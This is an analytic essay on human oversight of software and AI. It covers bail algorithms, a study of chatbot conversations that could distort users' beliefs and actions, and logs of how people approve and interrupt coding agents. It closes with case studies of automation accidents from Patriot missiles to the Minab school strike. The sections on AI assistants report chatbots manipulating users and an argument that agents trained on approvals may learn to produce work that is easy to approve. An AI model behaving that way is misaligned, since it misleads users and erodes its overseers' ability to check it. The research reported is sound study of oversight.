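De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on software. Court records suggest that haste doesn't always have this effect. Utah's judges decided from a file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers, and still imposed cash bail in 72 per cent of the cases where they could see that the PSA favoured release. People in a hurry may rely on the tool or on their own habits, and those judges seem to have had a firm habit of requiring bail.

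Having to justify an override should make people defer more. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged call, and investigations of the highest-risk calls rose sharply and stayed up. In Kentucky, where judges could ignore a recommendation without penalty, the effect of the recommendations faded. The two places differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to the approval rule, and Allegheny's screeners still dismissed a third of flagged calls. If getting approval is too burdensome, staff may also start using their judgement elsewhere in their work. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where such tools tended to move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the work, which an override rate does not measure.

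Access to other information probably improves overrides most. Allegheny's screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's records, including the facts that the tool had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. The tool gave them a score with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or led them not to open the records at all. But more information isn't enough, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had information that the algorithm lacked, and used it badly.

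Protection from blame may explain why a recommendation alone changed the decisions of Kentucky's judges. Albright reasons that if recommendations affect only a judge's predictions, they should not change her decisions when she already has the score. If they also protect her from blame, a recommendation to release should make her more lenient, because she can share responsibility with the tool's designers if the defendant commits a crime. The results fit the second account. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and whose scores can't have given judges much information. Judges might also have read the new policy as a sign that the state wanted fewer people in jail, which would produce a similar pattern.

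Judges' behaviour around elections also suggests that blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. A judge can be blamed by name if she releases a defendant against the tool's advice and he then hurts someone, but if she detains him, nobody can show that he would have stayed out of trouble and returned for his trial.

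## Logs of people using AI assistants and agents

Someone who asks an AI assistant for help with a difficult message has more to evaluate than a judge who accepts or rejects a single recommendation based on a risk score. She gets a finished draft and has to decide whether it is accurate and wise, and whether it says what she means. If she sends it unchanged, the assistant has in effect determined what she says, even though she could have changed any of it.

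An AI agent also takes actions. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, it reads files, runs commands, edits the code and tests the result, and at some steps it stops to ask for permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role, which ranges from directing the work, through approving some actions, to only observing. The user also has more to check. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

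Usage logs record what people do with AI assistants and agents on a scale that no experiment can match, but most of the logs belong to the companies that sell these systems.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs, values or actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and gave the researchers ratings and summaries.

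In their terms, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions are out of line with her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is scrub. It might press her into putting jobs first when she cares more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't reflect her view, which she sends because she is short of time.

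Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge it or act by their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't count if the person has satellite navigation. This concept of disempowerment has little to do with empowerment in bits, which measures what a person could change.

A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values or what she did next. The researchers therefore rated "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. For actions, a mild case is a user who asks whether to send a message now but keeps the decision. In a severe case, she hands over many decisions in several parts of her life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

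| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Users mostly asked for this help themselves, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely pushed back on the answers.

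A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a validation test, over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated as severe passes it. Small errors also matter a great deal when counting something rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the published rate.

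As well as potential harm, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100, and to have acted out of line with their values in about 1 in 5,600. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never go back to the chatbot to say so. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether many people have one such conversation or a few people have dozens.

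### Rising rates and favourable ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. More of the rated conversations were about personal subjects by the end, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers can't say why. Users may have come to trust Claude with more sensitive matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As Claude made fewer simple mistakes, complaints about them may also have become a smaller part of the sample.

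Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions than to conversations in general. Ratings were below average where there were signs that value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but low ratings are to be expected there because the researchers identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

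Companies use people's preferences to train assistants, so a company that trained directly on these ratings could end up rewarding the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues worry about, much as the simulated recommenders learned to change their users' tastes. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common.

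### How often people approve, interrupt and take over

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had already run 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

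Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have stopped approving each step but still monitor the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, put it less favourably, saying that experienced users grant the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The rise in interruptions may not mean closer supervision. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt it. A turn with automatic approval may also contain more actions. Suppose a new user's turns average five actions and an experienced user's average 20. At the published rates, the new user would interrupt once per 100 actions and the experienced user once per 222.

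Independent logs show that people mostly correct agents after the fact. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, but pushed back on its response after about 46 per cent of prompts, even when they left all the coding to the agent. Objecting at that point is soon enough to fix a badly written function but too late to prevent the deletion of a database. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had reported the opposite from its own logs.

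People also take work back from agents. In Anthropic's data, 7 per cent of interruptions came from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, and another 7 per cent from users who had received enough help to continue alone. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44 per cent of the code that agents wrote remained in the final version, though the agents themselves may have replaced some of the rest.

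### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If the testers refused ordinary requests about as often as real users do, which is 3 per cent of the time, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones after 50 or more requests.

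Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully.

Wu and colleagues, who have no such product to promote, surveyed 203 developers and found a similar habit. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make people more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per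 cent of the others. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have affected both awareness and approval.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and "at least one of seven" is a low threshold. The share for any single kind of action ranged from 21 per cent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36 per cent, for using the internet or outside services.

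Experience with the work may affect how carefully people review an agent's output more than experience with the tool does. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written code changes that software projects had accepted. The projects' core developers reviewed the changes more deeply than occasional contributors, who tended to accept them even when checks were incomplete.

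### Complacency or better-placed checks

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon, three of which could destroy something. One programmer approves each action separately, but by the hundredth she has stopped reading them. Another lets the routine actions run and has the agent stop before the three dangerous ones. She may have more control than the first programmer, because she still reads what she approves. A third might approve nothing because she has stopped caring what the agent does. Judged by the number of approvals, the first programmer would seem to have far more control than the other two, who would look almost the same.

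Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully at certain points. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its individual actions. A plan is arguably the better place to object, since it settles many later steps. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

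But the same survey found little sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other precautions. They tended to review requests less closely, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to make them catch dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests.

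Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *SWE-Together* (2026) found that more capable agents needed fewer corrections, although its users were simulated. An employer could tell these explanations apart by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands and comparing how many of them staff catch when asked to approve every action and when asked to approve only a few.

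### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that complacency is only the first problem. A user has to pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. She starts to approve its actions by habit and loses track of what it is doing. Because she does less of the underlying work, she also loses the skill to judge it. If developers then train agents on her approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, which weakens her judgement further.

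This is Bainbridge's irony with a training loop added, and the evidence for it gets thinner at each step.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| People approve without close attention | Studies and first-hand accounts of agents, and older research on automation |
| They lose track of what the agent is doing | A study of developers using coding agents, and older research on automation |
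| Their skills fade | Older research on automation, and studies of chatbots and other generative AI |
| Training on approvals makes this worse | Studies of chatbots; the loop itself is a possibility |

Anthropic's testers and Wu and colleagues' survey now support the first step quite well. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and others, which found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. This also weakens the case for checking plans instead of actions, because approving a good plan gives no protection if the agent doesn't follow it.

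The claim about skills is the most important, but no long-term data on agents supports it. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Like the colonoscopy results, this may reflect less effort rather than lost skill. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, so a night's sleep might reverse it. Wu and colleagues' respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, which leaves little history to study. Still, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and people who hand over that much of their work have far less chance to practise.

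Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it. Sharma and colleagues found favourable ratings that are consistent with the loop, but those ratings come from chat, and the scoring model Anthropic used in training didn't clearly favour disempowering answers.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is strong. The second is harder to assess because experienced users clearly change how they supervise agents, but nobody has measured whether they catch more mistakes as a result.

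Some of their remedies would be worth trying even if nobody's skills fade. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the user reviews them once, in context. Employers could give reviewers a break when they start missing planted errors, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Having programmers regularly work without an agent is more expensive and makes most sense if skills do fade. It could also help show whether they do, if employers randomly chose which programmers worked this way and tested everyone's ability to find faults a year later.

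## Accidents and inquiries

Anthropic's testers lost nothing when they approved a dangerous command, but failed reviews elsewhere have killed people or left them in debt. People have tried to reconstruct what went wrong through official inquiries, lawsuits and journalism. These failures have three different causes, though people often attribute them all to automation bias. A reviewer may defer to the software when she could have found its mistake, she may lack the time or information to find it, or nobody may be checking at all. Only the first fits the usual definition of automation bias, because distrusting the software wouldn't help with the other two.

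### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires at those it classifies as threats. Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode (human in the loop), it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode (human on the loop), it fires unless an operator stops it.

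During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They checked for the coded signal that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and if the missile had been real, holding fire could have killed them.

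The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display, so the aircrew didn't know that they weren't identifying themselves.

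The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. One was that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons worldwide, when it should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. Another was that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the system would probably have reclassified it.

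The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so he had in effect approved a shot without realising it. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

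An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he traces the operators' failings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this. The Army board also called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training.

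The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust its software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. A crew expecting a heavy attack would have no reason to suspect that so many were false.

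The board recommended giving operators more control, with matching displays and training. Hawley is less sure that people can do the job, which a general described to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ballistic missiles also leave too little time for a person to manage each step. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, which Hawley says effectively removed them from combat. The restriction protected friendly aircraft, but it would have been dangerous if Iraq had launched more missiles.

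### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The main official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

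ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* reports that the software detected a woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. At that speed, the car would have been almost 100 metres away. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* explains that the software couldn't determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and that its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely.

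The car kept going without giving the safety driver a recommendation to accept or reject. To override it, she had to notice the danger herself and brake, which would probably have caused nothing worse than a sudden stop. But the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip, and police had concluded that she was watching a television programme.

According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and prevented its own software from braking immediately in an emergency, relying on the driver instead. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, and the car avoided the woman in 17 of the simulations. Volvo had an interest in showing that its brakes worked, but the result suggests that the built-in braking might well have prevented the death.

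The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause. It listed three contributing factors, which were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with their "automation complacency", and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this ranking inexplicable. He points out that the vehicle had made 72 routine trips along the test route, and argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable. This suggests that a more conscientious driver might also have missed the woman, though it may not excuse watching television.

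Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's concept of the "moral crumple zone" fits this outcome fairly well, although the driver, unlike many people in that position, could have braked and had several seconds to do so.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS issued findings of unemployment fraud against thousands of people in Michigan, often without staff reviewing the case. According to Michigan Public (2015), MiDAS searched for claims in which the worker's information didn't match the employer's, then quickly issued a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Nobody at the unemployment agency could override these findings, so the accused had to challenge them.

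The state later reviewed the cases. In the first group, which the computer had decided alone, 20,965 of 22,427 findings were wrong, or 93 per cent (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) published interim figures for a second group of about 28,000 cases, in which staff had some involvement. It had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent.

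The difference between 93 per cent wrong and 47.5 per cent wrong does not show that human involvement halved the error rate. The two groups probably contained different kinds of case, and "some level of staff involvement" may often have meant very little. If both groups had started with the same mixture of true and false accusations, staff would have had to throw out more than nine in ten of the false ones, while keeping all the true ones, to produce the lower figure. It would be odd if staff that good at spotting false accusations still let through a set that was almost half false.

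Staff may also have been given the same misleading figures as the computer. In 72 per cent of the staff-involved cases that were reversed, the agency had originally averaged a worker's wages over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns 7,800 dollars in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging makes it look as if she earned 600 dollars every week, including the weeks when she truthfully reported earning nothing. Even a careful caseworker who sees only the average will reach the same result as the computer.

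The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015. Two years later, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), it had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases in a wider review and was refunding $20.8 million. None of the people in that review had appealed.

### Insurance claims denied in batches

Michigan's software could act without a person, but at the American health insurer Cigna, doctors signed the denials. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna had built a system, PxDx, that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

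*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." The doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds. The 1.2-second figure is therefore best understood as an average over batches, not the length of a very fast review. The article adds that many states require medical directors to review patient files. A doctor would have needed to open the file to override a denial for a good reason. Reviewing 300,000 files at five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours.

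Cigna says it uses the technology to check coding, and OPB reports that the company denies using it to cut costs at patients' expense. If the software only caught routine coding errors, most of the denials could have been correct. The figures show how quickly doctors signed the denials, but not how many were wrong. Appeals would reveal little about this, because customers of US insurers appealed only about 0.2 per cent of denials in 2021, according to federal data. At that rate, 300,000 denials would produce around 600 appeals.

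Two members sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they argued that state rules entitled them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. The allegations in the complaint repeat the 1.2-second figure and closely follow ProPublica's description of the system, so they provide little independent confirmation.

### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

The evidence is weaker still for Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972, Abraham (2024) reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of people for possible assassination. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war could adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence.

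One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male. This check could catch only a few kinds of mistake. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), +972 put Lavender's error rate at 10 per cent. If 10 of every 100 people it marked were marked wrongly, and 9 of those 10 were men, confirming the target's sex would save one person. An officer who rejected a name would have given up a possible target, whereas wrongly accepting one could have killed the man and anyone near him.

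The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers used AI, but said that the output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. This differs from Abraham's account mainly over how much people examined before deciding, since someone who approves a strike after 20 seconds has still made the decision.

The 20-second figure comes from one unnamed source's description of his usual practice, and many reports have repeated it as though it described the whole army. Without the army's records, outsiders can't establish how typical he was, what counted as an error in the 10 per cent figure, or how often officers rejected a name, so an investigation of this kind can justify an inquiry but not replace one.

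### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, but officials involved in it described their findings to Bloomberg, in an article the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

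The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the military's main database still listed it as part of the base. Staff fed this listing, along with many others, into Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. The site became a recommended target for the first day of the war. Satellite images had shown a wall between the school and the base since about 2017, and a football pitch by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

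The officials described several missed chances to find the mistake. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, for reasons that are unclear. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The White House wanted an overwhelming attack, and the strikes hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Leaving out one doubtful target would have reduced that number by less than 0.1 per cent. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

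Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) had earlier reached a similar view after interviewing former military officials and others. He argued that people had missed the changes and that AI might have caught them, since even an internet search turned up the school. Human error and reliance on software may both have contributed. People created the error and left it in the database for years, so slower human review had evidently failed too. But rushed staff who expected software to find such errors were even less likely to look for them. Palantir has since added a function that checks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

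UN investigators found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, and concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. This may well be true of Minab, where the target passed through several stages of human review.

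Supporters of Maven also claim that it makes strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. That harm increased after Maven was introduced, but this doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time as the software.

### Telling the three causes apart

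One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have happened if the person had distrusted the software. In Tempe, a suspicious driver would have watched the road and might well have braked, so over-reliance explains much of the failure. A suspicious doctor at Cigna could not have judged a claim from a list in 1.2 seconds and would have had to open the file, which the company's system was designed to avoid. In the Michigan cases that MiDAS decided alone, no person was involved in the decision who could have distrusted the software.

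The Tornado case is harder to classify. The crew had a minute, no identification signal and a poor connection to headquarters, so they might have fired even if they had doubted the system. But they had also learned to shoot early, and a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. The officer's error in the F/A-18 case was more a misunderstanding of the system than deference to it. At Minab, the officials' account includes all three causes: staff who expected Maven to catch errors, too little time, and a missing review team.

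The right remedy depends on whether reviewers defer to software because of automation bias or because they lack the time or information to check it. Asking people to judge a case before they see the software's answer may reduce deference, but it would not have helped a Michigan caseworker who had only an averaged wage and needed the weekly figures. Warning Cigna's doctors about automation bias would also have achieved little without more time per claim. An organisation that describes a shortage of time or staff as a psychological weakness in its reviewers can offer them training and leave their workload unchanged.

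### Why these cases give no rate

Investigators chose these cases because of their bad outcomes, so the cases leave out any Patriot crews who doubted a false alarm and held their fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal accounts of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody can calculate from them how often crews caught the system's mistakes.

Even when the numbers are known, the rate of friendly fire depends on what the losses are measured against. American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in 2003, two of which were friendly aircraft, and Hawley gives this as an 18 per cent rate of friendly fire. Measured against the 41,000 coalition flights, the rate is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The 18 per cent figure helps in judging whether to trust a decision to fire, and the figure of one in 20,000 helps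 in judging how dangerous it was to fly. Neither shows what share of wrong classifications operators accepted.

Michigan is a partial exception because the state reviewed tens of thousands of fraud findings, including those nobody had challenged. The 93 per cent figure is therefore a real error rate for the cases reviewed. But it comes from one badly designed system and covers only people accused of fraud, so it does not measure the fraud that MiDAS missed.

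Inquiries also differ in how far back they look for causes. The British inquiry into the Tornado listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, while the NTSB put the safety driver first and her employer second. If the NTSB had begun with Uber's decision to disable the emergency braking, it could have listed the driver as a contributing factor on the same facts. A count of how often official inquiries blame the operator would therefore reflect investigators' methods as well as operators' mistakes.
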